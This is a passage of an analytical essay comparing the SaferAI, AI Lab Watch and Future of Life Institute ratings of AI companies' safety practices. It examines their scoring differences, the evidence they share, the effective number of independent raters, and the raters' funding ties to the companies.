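| Setting a risk tolerance | 8.75% | 4% | 22% | Meta +1.6 |
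| Turning the tolerance into thresholds | 16.25% | 25% | 34% | Meta +1.5 |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 27% | 20% | Google DeepMind +1.8 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 12% | 15% | Meta +0.8 |

Meta's biggest advantage over Google DeepMind is in risk modelling, and it is larger than Meta's whole lead. Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios for the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Google DeepMind regains nearly all of those points by covering more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. Meta also scores about 0.7 points higher on monitoring for new risks after release, which the table includes under risk treatment.

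The point about wording is less convincing. The quoted phrase comes from Google DeepMind's passage on checking whether its safeguards still work. Google DeepMind and Meta both get 50% for that criterion in the detailed scores, but the paper's commentary gives Google DeepMind 75%, the highest of the twelve. Google DeepMind also outscores Meta by 50% to 25% on how precisely it describes safeguards against misuse, although it lists them only as measures it "may include". Cautious wording probably lowered Google DeepMind's score somewhat, but Meta leads mostly because it published threat scenarios and stated which outcomes it regards as unacceptable.

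Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety. If that fully explained the differences, raters who looked only at the frameworks should agree on which is better. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades frameworks separately in its Safety Frameworks domain, so those grades can be compared with SaferAI's ratings. In Winter 2025, FLI gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, a full letter grade apart, whereas SaferAI rated the two companies practically level. In Summer 2026, after Meta had published a fuller framework, FLI still graded Google DeepMind higher, with a C to Meta's C-.

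The claim is therefore fair for AI Lab Watch, which counts things SaferAI ignores, but only partly true of the FLI Index. FLI's panel and SaferAI's researchers disagree about these two companies even on frameworks alone, so part of the difference comes from how they measure the same thing.

A September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework seems to have widened the difference. SaferAI had supplied the analysis for the Future of Life Institute's framework domain that summer. Meta scored 33% to Google DeepMind's 17% in the institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), and 36% to 31% in its *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The panel nevertheless gave both companies a D+.

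After the revision, Stelling and colleagues listed five changes for the worse, including vaguer capability thresholds and a clause that lets Google DeepMind justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. But SaferAI's score for the company's coverage of known risks rose from 18% to 43%, while its total score stayed at 20%. FLI's panel raised the company's grade from D+ to C+. The panel's reviewers may have valued the wider coverage more than SaferAI did, or the two who joined that winter may have been more generous, but the published averages don't show which.

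### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind led OpenAI by 3.6 points on AI Lab Watch in July 2025. It was ahead by 2.7 points on safety research, 1.6 on planning, 1.3 on scheming prevention and 0.6 on security. OpenAI was ahead by 1.5 on information sharing, 0.8 on risk assessment and 0.1 on misuse. By September Google DeepMind's overall lead had shrunk to about two points, judging by the five category scores in the last version Stein-Perlman published and assuming the other two scores had not changed.

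The Future of Life Institute graded the same companies as follows in Summer 2025.

| FLI domain | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C | C- | D | F |
| Current Harms | B | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Safety Frameworks | C | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Existential Safety | F | D- | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | C- | D | D- | C- |
| Information Sharing | B | B | D | C+ |

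On FLI's index, OpenAI leads Google DeepMind in four domains and ties with it in Information Sharing. Google DeepMind leads only in Existential Safety, which covers safety research and plans for controlling very capable systems. These are also the subjects where it outscores OpenAI on AI Lab Watch. Both indices put OpenAI slightly ahead on risk assessment. The raters therefore mostly agree on the topics they both cover, except for information sharing, where Stein-Perlman scored OpenAI well above Google DeepMind and FLI's panel gave both a B.

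The two indices differ mainly in scope. AI Lab Watch has no category for present-day harms, company governance, or the quality of a safety framework as such. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.7 grade points in each of the first two of these FLI domains. Averaging only the three remaining FLI domains gives Google DeepMind 1.80 and OpenAI 1.67, the same order as in AI Lab Watch. Google DeepMind's lead is too small to rely on because the published letters are rounded averages, but OpenAI no longer has a clear advantage.

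The category weights add to the effect. The four categories in which Google DeepMind leads make up 53% of the AI Lab Watch total, whereas Existential Safety makes up only a sixth of FLI's.

### SaferAI's change of scope

In 2025, SaferAI switched from rating developers on all their public documents to rating them on their frameworks alone, which is close to an experiment on scope. If scope matters as much as the comparison above suggests, the switch should have hurt Google DeepMind, because its many research publications no longer counted.

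Google DeepMind lost second place to OpenAI, and TIME reported that its score had fallen. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the reports didn't account for all of the company's safety work.

However, much else changed between the two ratings. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that SaferAI had originally rated both OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", so the gap that was later reversed may have been small. SaferAI told TIME that some of the changes in scores came from making its method more detailed. It had also added governance, where OpenAI is much stronger than Google DeepMind. But governance can't have been decisive, at least in the December paper, because OpenAI would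 still lead by 33% to 23% without it.

The companies' documents changed as well. OpenAI published a new version of its framework in April 2025. Meta and xAI had both published frameworks that February, and Meta's score rose from 14% to 22% and xAI's from 0% to 18%. Anthropic's score fell, partly because it had dropped commitments on insider threats shortly before releasing Claude 4.

The FLI Index gives more reason for caution, because OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind there too. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind 1.55 and OpenAI 1.32. By July 2025 OpenAI led by 2.10 to 1.76. FLI had not restricted its evidence to frameworks. About half of the swing came from Current Harms, where OpenAI's grade rose from D+ to B and Google DeepMind's stayed at C+. FLI's indicators and panel had also changed, so its result is no easier to interpret than SaferAI's. Still, because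 OpenAI passed Google DeepMind in both indices over the same period, SaferAI's narrower scope is unlikely to be the full explanation. A better test would be to score the same documents under both of SaferAI's methods.

### Meta and xAI

Meta ranked above xAI on AI Lab Watch in July 2025 because of one category, safety research. Meta scored 28% in that category and xAI scored zero, which added 3.9 points to Meta's total. Without it, Meta would have had 0.7 points and xAI 2.9, because xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks and Meta scored zero.

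Research did not help Meta in the FLI Index. FLI counts it under Existential Safety, where Meta and xAI both got an F, so their grades hardly reflect any difference in how much they publish. xAI gained 1.0 grade points on Meta in Governance and 1.3 in Information Sharing, and lost 1.0 in Risk Assessment.

All three causes contribute to this reversal. The indices differ in scope, since AI Lab Watch leaves out governance, and in weighting. The raters agree that xAI shares more information, but information sharing counts for a sixth of FLI's total and only 8% of AI Lab Watch's. Measurement explains part of the difference on safety research, because FLI's reviewers grade it together with a company's strategy for controlling advanced AI, while Stein-Perlman scores it separately.

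SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both rank Meta above xAI, but for unrelated reasons. In SaferAI's December paper, Meta leads by about five points, and 3.8 of those come from risk treatment, where it scores 20% to xAI's 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI zero for its measures to protect models from theft, because xAI's framework says only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave both companies 0% for misuse prevention and for security.

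SaferAI's total scores can also change little while their component scores change a lot. xAI's total fell only from 18% to 16% between July and December 2025, as the company replaced its draft framework with a final version. But its score for identifying risks rose from 5% to 22%, and its score for setting a risk tolerance fell from 57% to 13%.

FLI now agrees with the others about this pair. It has ranked Meta ahead of xAI since Summer 2026, including on frameworks, where Meta has a C- and xAI a D. Meta's framework grade was a D+ the winter before. That improvement adds about 0.07 to an average of six domains, roughly a third of the rise in Meta's overall score, so the new framework was not the only reason Meta moved up.

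### Changing the weights on AI Lab Watch

The weights on AI Lab Watch are largely judgment calls. The simplest way to check how much they affect the ranking is to weight all seven categories equally.

| Company | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 15% |
| Meta | 5% | 4% |
| xAI | 3% | 4% |

The top three companies keep their places, and Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI grows from 3.6 to 4.7 points. Changing their order would take much more lopsided weights. Information sharing would have to count for about 23% of the total instead of 8%, with the other categories reduced in proportion, for OpenAI to catch up with Google DeepMind. The weight on planning would have to rise from 6% to about 39% for Google DeepMind to catch up with Anthropic.

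Meta and xAI tie under equal weights, since each company's category scores add up to 31. The same weights would put xAI ahead by 5.3% to 4.7% on the September scores, again assuming no change in the two missing categories. Their order on AI Lab Watch therefore depends on Stein-Perlman's view that publishing safety research matters more than sharing information about risks.

The result for the top three fits the small share that Berg and colleagues attribute to weight. Narrow leads are more sensitive to weighting, and Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking is one of them. If risk treatment counted for about 34% of SaferAI's total instead of 25%, the two companies would tie.

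## Tracing the evidence and criteria the indices share

Reweighting AI Lab Watch leaves its top three companies in place, but no set of weights can correct an error in the evidence. If two raters rely on the same mistaken document, their scores will agree because they share its error. Shared evidence means any documents, data or judgments used in more than one index. The three indices share a lot of evidence, partly because all three raters read the companies' own documents and partly because FLI uses the other two raters' work.

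### Company documents and common questions

All three raters read safety frameworks. FLI and Stein-Perlman also read system cards and research papers. SaferAI counted those too in 2024 but no longer does. An error in a framework can therefore affect all three current ratings, and one in a system card can affect two.

The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has 16 pages on tests of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute listed more than ten such tests in its Summer 2025 evidence, classed the card's account as highly detailed, and found no such tests for the models from xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. AI Lab Watch also scored Anthropic far above xAI on testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither rater could observe the tests. If the card overstated how hard Anthropic had tried to draw out dangerous abilities, both would have overrated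 the company, and comparing their scores would not have exposed the mistake.

Gaps in what companies publish also affect every index, so a company with excellent but secret security would gain little from any of them. The Future of Life Institute does not assess what companies invest in protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch has a security category, but none of the five companies rated by all three indices scored above 5% in it. SaferAI can credit only the commitments a company makes in its framework.

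The raters also assess many of the same things. Five of AI Lab Watch's seven categories, which carry 76% of its total weight, cover subjects that FLI grades too: dangerous-capability tests, preparations against scheming, safety research, planning and information sharing. SaferAI's governance criteria overlap with FLI's Governance and Accountability domain, for instance on whether staff can speak up about risks.

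Some of FLI's evidence has no counterpart in the other indices. This evidence includes the company survey and an analysis of whistleblowing policies, which FLI prepared with support from OAISIS, a nonprofit for AI insiders who want to report risks. In Summer 2025, Anthropic finished half a point ahead of OpenAI even though OpenAI answered the survey and Anthropic did not, so survey answers don't explain that lead.

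### What FLI took from the other two raters

Each FLI report since mid-2025 has a section on the outside work it incorporates. The table combines information from those sections and the grading sheets.

| FLI edition | From SaferAI | From AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Criteria, scores and supporting quotations | Counts of safety papers for four companies |
| Winter 2025 | Indicators | List of safety papers, which FLI extended |
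| Summer 2026 | Indicators and underlying evidence | List of safety papers, which FLI extended |

SaferAI's influence was greatest in Summer 2025, when the Future of Life Institute wrote that its Safety Frameworks domain "imports" SaferAI's assessment. The grading sheets listed SaferAI's scores for five companies on 66 criteria as of 24 June, along with the totals: 36% for Anthropic, 34% for OpenAI, 26% for Meta, 22% for Google DeepMind and 19% for xAI. Reviewers could look up the framework passages behind each score and then chose their own grades.

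The panel agreed with SaferAI about the top two, giving Anthropic an average of 2.15 and OpenAI 2.0. It gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 1.5 each, although their SaferAI totals differed by up to seven points. FLI says its reviewers' weightings account for the differences from SaferAI's results.

That explanation is plausible. One reviewer reported emphasizing risk treatment and governance, and averaging only those two of SaferAI's four dimensions gives xAI 20.5%, Google DeepMind 19.5% and Meta 17%. This puts the three much closer together and removes Meta's lead. But if weightings account for the differences, the panel must have largely accepted SaferAI's judgments on the individual criteria, and any error in those judgments would then have entered both indices.

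The reviewers' comments suggest the same thing. They praised Meta's framework for its threat modelling and ongoing monitoring, the two strengths that Stelling and colleagues later named. Both groups had access to the framework and could have noticed these strengths independently. But the reviewers also had a sheet showing that SaferAI gave Meta 69% for risk modelling, when the next-best score was 41%.

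By 17 July, SaferAI had lowered all five totals, Meta's by four points and the others by one or two. FLI's grading had ended on 9 July, so its reviewers had used the older totals.

For its Winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute kept SaferAI's indicators but left all scoring to its own reviewers. One passage in the report still credits SaferAI with the analysis, but the grading sheets describe each framework in words and omit SaferAI's percentages. Google DeepMind's framework grade rose that winter, possibly in part because reviewers no longer saw SaferAI's score of 22% while grading.

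SaferAI supplied material again for Summer 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI shared the evidence base behind its own ratings, which FLI consulted when building the grading sheets. FLI's reviewers again did all the scoring, but the criteria and the selection of evidence can still influence a grade. The sheets describe each framework under SaferAI's headings, such as known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling, so reviewers are more likely to notice strengths and weaknesses that fit those headings.

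The indices borrow little in other directions. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for a finding that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in the company's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version. The finding comes from outside the framework, so it should not have affected xAI's rating.

### The list of safety papers

FLI's Existential Safety domain includes an indicator on technical safety research. In Summer 2025, FLI used a count of papers from Stein-Perlman's list as evidence for this indicator and added figures for xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The list covers work that might help avert large-scale harm, such as research on the inner workings of models, and excludes system cards and papers about making models more capable. Stein-Perlman also scores safety research on AI Lab Watch, so the same papers count in both indices.

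| Measure, mid-2025 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers since 2023 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| AI Lab Watch, safety research | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| FLI, Existential Safety | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

All three rows rank the companies in the same order. The first two were likely to agree because both reflect Stein-Perlman's view of which research matters. The match with FLI's grades is more interesting because research is only one of four indicators in that domain.

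The paper count may have influenced the panel, but other evidence gave a similar order. FLI found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provided many mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, while OpenAI provided one. It found no mentoring or funding of outside researchers by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Reviewers also marked OpenAI down for losing most of its safety researchers, which a paper count would not show.

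In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) again gave credit for research. It reported that the top three companies had no explicit strategy for existential safety and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. By then FLI had added to Stein-Perlman's list of papers, which was last updated in September 2025, by including later papers and work from companies the list had never covered. The older entries still depended on Stein-Perlman's judgment about which papers were relevant.

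The list cannot have moved the overall scores far. In Summer 2025 the best and worst Existential Safety grades were one grade point apart. If the paper count had caused that entire difference, it would have accounted for only 0.17 of Anthropic's 2.27-point overall lead over DeepSeek.

### How many independent raters there are

Raters who read the same documents may agree because the evidence is clear, just as two doctors may agree because an X-ray clearly shows a fracture. The doctors' agreement is misleading only if something on the X-ray leads them both to the same wrong diagnosis. Likewise, the raters' agreement is misleading only if their errors are related, where an error is the difference between the score a company gets and the score it deserves.

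Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all raters make errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. Statisticians measure the size of errors by their variance, the average squared error. If each rater's errors have variance *v*, then averaging the scores of *n* raters leaves an error with this variance:

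variance of the average = (*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging *k* independent raters would leave a variance of *v* / *k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent raters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three raters with uncorrelated errors count as three independent raters. Even a modest correlation of *r* = 0.3 reduces that to 1.9. At *r* = 0.7 they count as 3 / 2.4, or 1.25, and if their errors are identical they count as one.

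*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much information one more expert adds when that expert's views correlate with those of the others. At *r* = 0.7, two raters count as 1.18 independent raters, and a third adds only 0.07. The effective number can never exceed 1 / *r*, or 1.43 here, however many raters there are. A fourth safety index would therefore add little if it relied on the same documents and criteria, but one with different evidence could add much more.

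The formula also applies within FLI's panel, whose members all read the same evidence sheets. Seven reviewers with a correlation of *r* = 0.7 would count as 1.35 independent reviewers. Averaging scores across a large panel can reduce the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the sheets.

Some pairs of raters probably have more closely correlated errors than others. FLI and SaferAI shared criteria and scores in Summer 2025, while SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have much less in common. If the errors are of equal size, the formula still works with the average of the three correlations. For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 average 0.6 and give an effective number of 1.36.

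These values of *r* are all illustrative. Nobody knows the real value for the safety indices, and it cannot be inferred from how well the raters agree. Measuring the raters' errors would require the correct safety scores, which are not available.

The table below shows why agreement among raters doesn't prove their scores are accurate. It divides the variance in each rater's scores into real differences between companies, errors all the raters share, and errors unique to that rater. The numbers are invented, and the table treats the three parts as unrelated.

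| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences in safety | 8 | 3 |
| Shared errors | 0 | 5 |
| Each rater's own errors | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between their errors (*r*) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of three raters | 3 | 1.2 |

The correlation between scores is the share of the total variance that the raters have in common, whether it comes from real differences in safety or from shared errors, and it is 8 out of 10 in both cases. The correlation between errors is the share of the error variance that the raters have in common, which is 0 out of 2 in Case A and 5 out of 7 in Case B. Real differences in safety make up 80% of the total variance in Case A and only 30% in Case B, but someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart.

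The July 2025 comparison has the same limit, but it allows one indirect check. Kendall's tau was the same for every pair of indices. If borrowing were the main reason for the agreement, tau should have been higher for FLI and SaferAI than for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which share less. This is weak evidence against a large effect from borrowing, because the comparison covers only five companies.

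### Recalculating the FLI Index without the borrowed domains

A more direct test is to drop Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the two FLI domains that use the other raters' work, and average the remaining four. If the borrowed material determined the order, removing it should change the order.

The Summer 2025 edition is the best one for this test because it contains the most borrowed material and the Future of Life Institute published its domain scores as decimals. The four remaining domains average 3.18 for Anthropic, 2.48 for OpenAI, 2.08 for Google DeepMind, 1.41 for xAI, 1.13 for Meta, 0.93 for Zhipu AI and 0.55 for DeepSeek. All seven companies keep their places, so the agreement with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is unchanged, with a Kendall's W of 0.82. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows from 0.54 to 0.70, mainly because Anthropic was only slightly ahead in the two domains left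 out.

For Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published only letter grades for each domain. Converting the letters to numbers gives a rough answer because FLI rounds scores down to the nearest letter, so a C can stand for anything from 2.0 to just under 2.3. The published overall scores help narrow the possibilities. Multiplying a company's overall score by six gives the sum of its six domain scores, and subtracting the lowest and highest possible scores for the two dropped domains leaves a range for the other four. The last column gives that range, excluding values that the four remaining letters don't allow.

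| Company | Published score, six domains | Four domains, from letters | Four domains, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.83 | 2.83–3.00 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.25 | 2.31–2.53 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.18 | 2.18–2.27 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.30–1.53 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.89–1.15 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87–1.14 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.47–0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35–0.71 |
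| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18–0.50 |

Averaging the letter grades in the four remaining domains keeps every company in the same place except Alibaba Cloud, which passes Z.ai. Rounding causes the swap, since both companies have the same letters in the two borrowed domains and Alibaba Cloud would also lead if we averaged the letters for all six. The ranges of their possible scores without the borrowed domains almost coincide, so we can't tell from the published grades which company would be ahead.

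The ranges for the top four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) do not overlap with each other or with any other company's, so their order is the same however FLI rounded. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also stay above the bottom three, whose order is uncertain.

The Winter 2025 results are less clear. The top three again stay in order, both on the Future of Life Institute's published letter grades and across the possible ranges. But xAI and Meta each average 1.0 on the four remaining domains and fall below Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which average between 1.2 and 1.3. Rounding could explain differences this small, though the direction makes sense because xAI and Meta had published frameworks and the Chinese companies had not. The borrowed domains may therefore have helped put the two American companies above some of their Chinese competitors that winter.

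Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have come first, second and third in all three editions of the FLI ranking even without the grades in the domains where FLI used SaferAI's assessment and Stein-Perlman's list. Those grades therefore do not explain why these three companies lead the ranking.

The test cannot remove influence that spread beyond the two domains. In Summer 2025, reviewers who saw Anthropic at the top of SaferAI's table may have graded it more generously in the other domains, similar to the halo effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings. FLI could check for this by having some reviewers grade those domains before seeing any material from SaferAI or AI Lab Watch.

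The test also does not remove the companies' own documents. Risk Assessment depends heavily on system cards, Governance and Accountability draws partly on company policies, as does Current Harms, and Information Sharing mostly rewards disclosure itself.

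## Checking the raters' outlook and ties to the companies

Removing the borrowed domains from the FLI Index takes out shared scores but doesn't correct for values the raters share. Raters who have the same idea of what makes AI dangerous, or who happen to like Anthropic, may reward the same companies without seeing each other's work. Critics have raised both possibilities.

### A shared view of what safety is

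When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, Dan Hendrycks wrote a long critical comment. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and also worries about extreme risks, so this was a dispute within the field. He thought the scorecard was fixated on rogue AI (systems that escape human control) and gave too little weight to dangers such as biological weapons. He also thought that if Stein-Perlman saw loss of control as the main extreme risk, the site should have said so at the top.

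Hendrycks also objected to how Stein-Perlman allotted the points:

- Having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check) earned twice as many points as red teaming. Closely related research then earned credit in two more sections.
- Companies got many points for voluntary commitments, which they could easily break.
- Start-ups such as Anthropic and OpenAI did better on security than large technology firms, which have spent years learning to protect their cloud services.
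- Research seemed to count as safety work only if its authors came from effective altruism, a movement with close links to the AI safety field. Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment research, while the site stated that companies like Meta published almost none.

The evidence is mixed. Hendrycks was surprised by Microsoft's 1% score for risk assessment, partly because the company had signed White House commitments to do such assessments, but those commitments were also voluntary.

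Stein-Perlman agreed with Hendrycks in part, disputed some facts without listing them, and offered a fuller reply if readers wanted one. Another reader thought Google protected its models better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but knew of no objective criteria for measuring it with public information. Stein-Perlman also argued that a promise to install a safeguard should sometimes earn credit if the plan is good, because a company may reasonably wait to install one that only stronger models need. Hendrycks had also complained that the scorecard penalized companies for releasing model weights. A commenter who had reviewed the project before launch called this a bug, and Stein-Perlman accepted that the criterion was flawed.

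Some of these objections are weaker against the scorecard as rewritten in 2025. Safety research is now a single category, and Google DeepMind scores slightly higher than Anthropic on security and on preventing scheming, the category most closely related to fears of rogue AI.

Removing both scheming prevention and safety research from the July 2025 totals leaves Anthropic with 17.3 points, OpenAI with 11.8, Google DeepMind with 11.5, xAI with 2.5 and Meta with 0.3. Anthropic stays first, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places, as do xAI and Meta, which produces exactly the order in FLI's Summer 2025 edition. The categories that best express Stein-Perlman's outlook therefore affect the order below Anthropic but do not explain its lead.

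The security objection could matter more. If Google DeepMind deserved about 59% for security instead of 5%, it would catch up with Anthropic, with all other scores unchanged. That would be a high score in a category about resisting the most capable attackers, but nobody outside the company can rule it out. Meta would stay behind OpenAI even with full marks for security.

A rater with a different outlook might rank the top companies differently. One reader of the launch post argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's position in the industry was bad for safety whatever precautions they took, because a lab inside a large technology company is only one of that company's many sources of revenue. A rater who scored commercial incentives rather than activities might well put Google DeepMind first.

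FLI's panel also has a recognizable outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and others on its panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last in that edition, told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. This resembles the flaw that Stein-Perlman had accepted two years earlier. FLI acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

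However, raters who are concerned about advanced AI don't necessarily approve of Anthropic. One reviewer in Summer 2026 rejected interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) as a primary safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention". FLI advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as interpretability. Another reviewer called the company's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

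The suspicion of favouritism also predates the FLI Index. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's 2024 launch post wrote that people worried about AI risk are often accused of preferring Anthropic because of social affiliation, and thought the accusation had some merit. The commenter said such people often knew little about how Anthropic differed from OpenAI, and hoped AI Lab Watch would give them concrete differences to point to. The scorecards now provide those differences, but that doesn't show whether social ties influenced the people who compiled them.

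### Funders, founders and holdings

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has links to all three raters and to Anthropic. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and sits on its five-member board. According to FLI's *Finances*, he has donated to the institute in the past and takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. He led the $124 million round that Anthropic (2021) announced shortly after its founding, and took part in the next round, of $580 million. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography, lists him as a former investor director of DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. Neither the biography nor FLI's finance page lists his current holdings.

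Tallinn's money also supports the other two raters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names him as the funder of $34.33 million in recommended grants. Several recipients are connected to the indices.

| Recipient | Recommended | Connection with the indices |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | $516,000 | Led by Sneha Revanur, an FLI reviewer |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | One of the three indices |
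| SaferAI | $311,000 | Produces one of the three indices |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | Directed by Robert Trager, an FLI reviewer since 2026 |
| OAISIS | $251,000 | Supported FLI's analysis of whistleblowing policies |

These are recommendations, and the fund warns that some might never become grants. SaferAI's figure includes $111,000 that depended on matching donations. But SaferAI had already received $90,000 in advance, and AI Lab Watch had received $170,000. Stein-Perlman's description of AI Lab Watch as unfunded was accurate when it launched but was no longer true in 2025.

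AI Lab Watch and SaferAI together account for about 2% of the round, which covered much of the AI safety field. The round also included just over $1 million in recommended grants for Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. Stein-Perlman and Hendrycks, one of the site's sharpest critics, therefore had the same backer. This shows how small the field is, and that people with the same funder can still disagree.

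FLI accepts no donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as examples. The rule does not mention directors' own investments. Musk gave seed funding for FLI's first grant programme soon after FLI was founded in 2014, but xAI failed in the latest index. FLI's largest donor by far, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, has no role in its decisions. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin does not necessarily agree with FLI's current political stance.

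The directors do not grade the companies. If Tallinn's investment affected the ranking, it would have to do so through less visible choices, such as which indicators FLI uses and whom it invites to the panel. There is no evidence that it did, and Tallinn has criticized Anthropic in public. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* describes his disappointment that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. FLI has since added an indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and a company with that policy would gain nothing from it.

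The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it chose reviewers with an "absence of conflicts of interest" but does not define a conflict. The reviewers' biographies in the report list posts and awards, not funding. Yet in its 2026 survey, FLI asked the companies it rates to describe any financial ties, governance ties or commercial dependency between themselves and their outside evaluators. Publishing the same information about the reviewers would let readers judge the panel's independence.

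SaferAI discloses less about its funding than FLI does. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports that SaferAI cannot publish a detailed list of its funders but describes them as institutions and individuals from the wider AI safety field. SaferAI rates Microsoft, and one of its advisers, Cornelia Kutterer, used to direct Microsoft's government affairs work in the EU.

SaferAI's most direct tie is to G42, which it rated third after helping to write G42's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic, but scores close to the median in the other three dimensions. With governance left out, G42 would average about 20% and drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. A company advised by a rater is likely to write what that rater looks for, so G42's score may be fair by SaferAI's criteria and still be high largely because of the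 help. This tie doesn't affect the agreement between the indices, since only SaferAI rates G42.

### How the raters treated Anthropic's retreats

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score in July 2025 partly because the company had dropped insider-threat commitments, which Campos told TIME was "very bad process". A rater that favoured Anthropic might have overlooked this weakening of its policies. SaferAI's method had changed too, so we can't tell how many points Anthropic lost for dropping the commitments.

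The Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel's response in 2026 is harder to interpret. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a commitment to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose. The table compares FLI's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 grades for the four companies whose pause commitments the reviewers said had weakened.

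| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Reviewers' other comments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Most detailed thresholds and threat modelling; a named responsible officer; outside reviews |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Sound mapping of security levels; no clear decision-maker and no audit |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Strong threat modelling; weak on chemical and biological risks; undisclosed thresholds |

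Anthropic's grade rose and Google DeepMind's fell, although reviewers criticized both for the same retreat. The reasons given for the difference are Anthropic's oversight measures: a Responsible Scaling Officer, a third party that checks whether the company follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. SaferAI had found a similar contrast in governance in earlier versions of the documents. Of the twelve companies SaferAI assessed, only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

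The domain's structure makes this result possible, because a pause commitment is only one element among many in its four indicators, and better documentation elsewhere can outweigh its loss. A rater who thinks a firm promise to stop is the most important part of a framework would have lowered Anthropic's grade. The panel's weighting reflects a judgment about what matters that benefits a company with thorough procedures, but it isn't evidence of favouritism.

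The rise may also be tiny. Because FLI rounds its grades, a move from C+ to B- can reflect a rise of anywhere from about 0.01 to almost 0.7 points, and the panel had changed slightly in the meantime. In any case, the grade does not decide first place. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points overall. Since each domain counts for a sixth of the total, Anthropic's framework score would have to drop by about 2.3 points, to roughly an F, for the two companies to tie.

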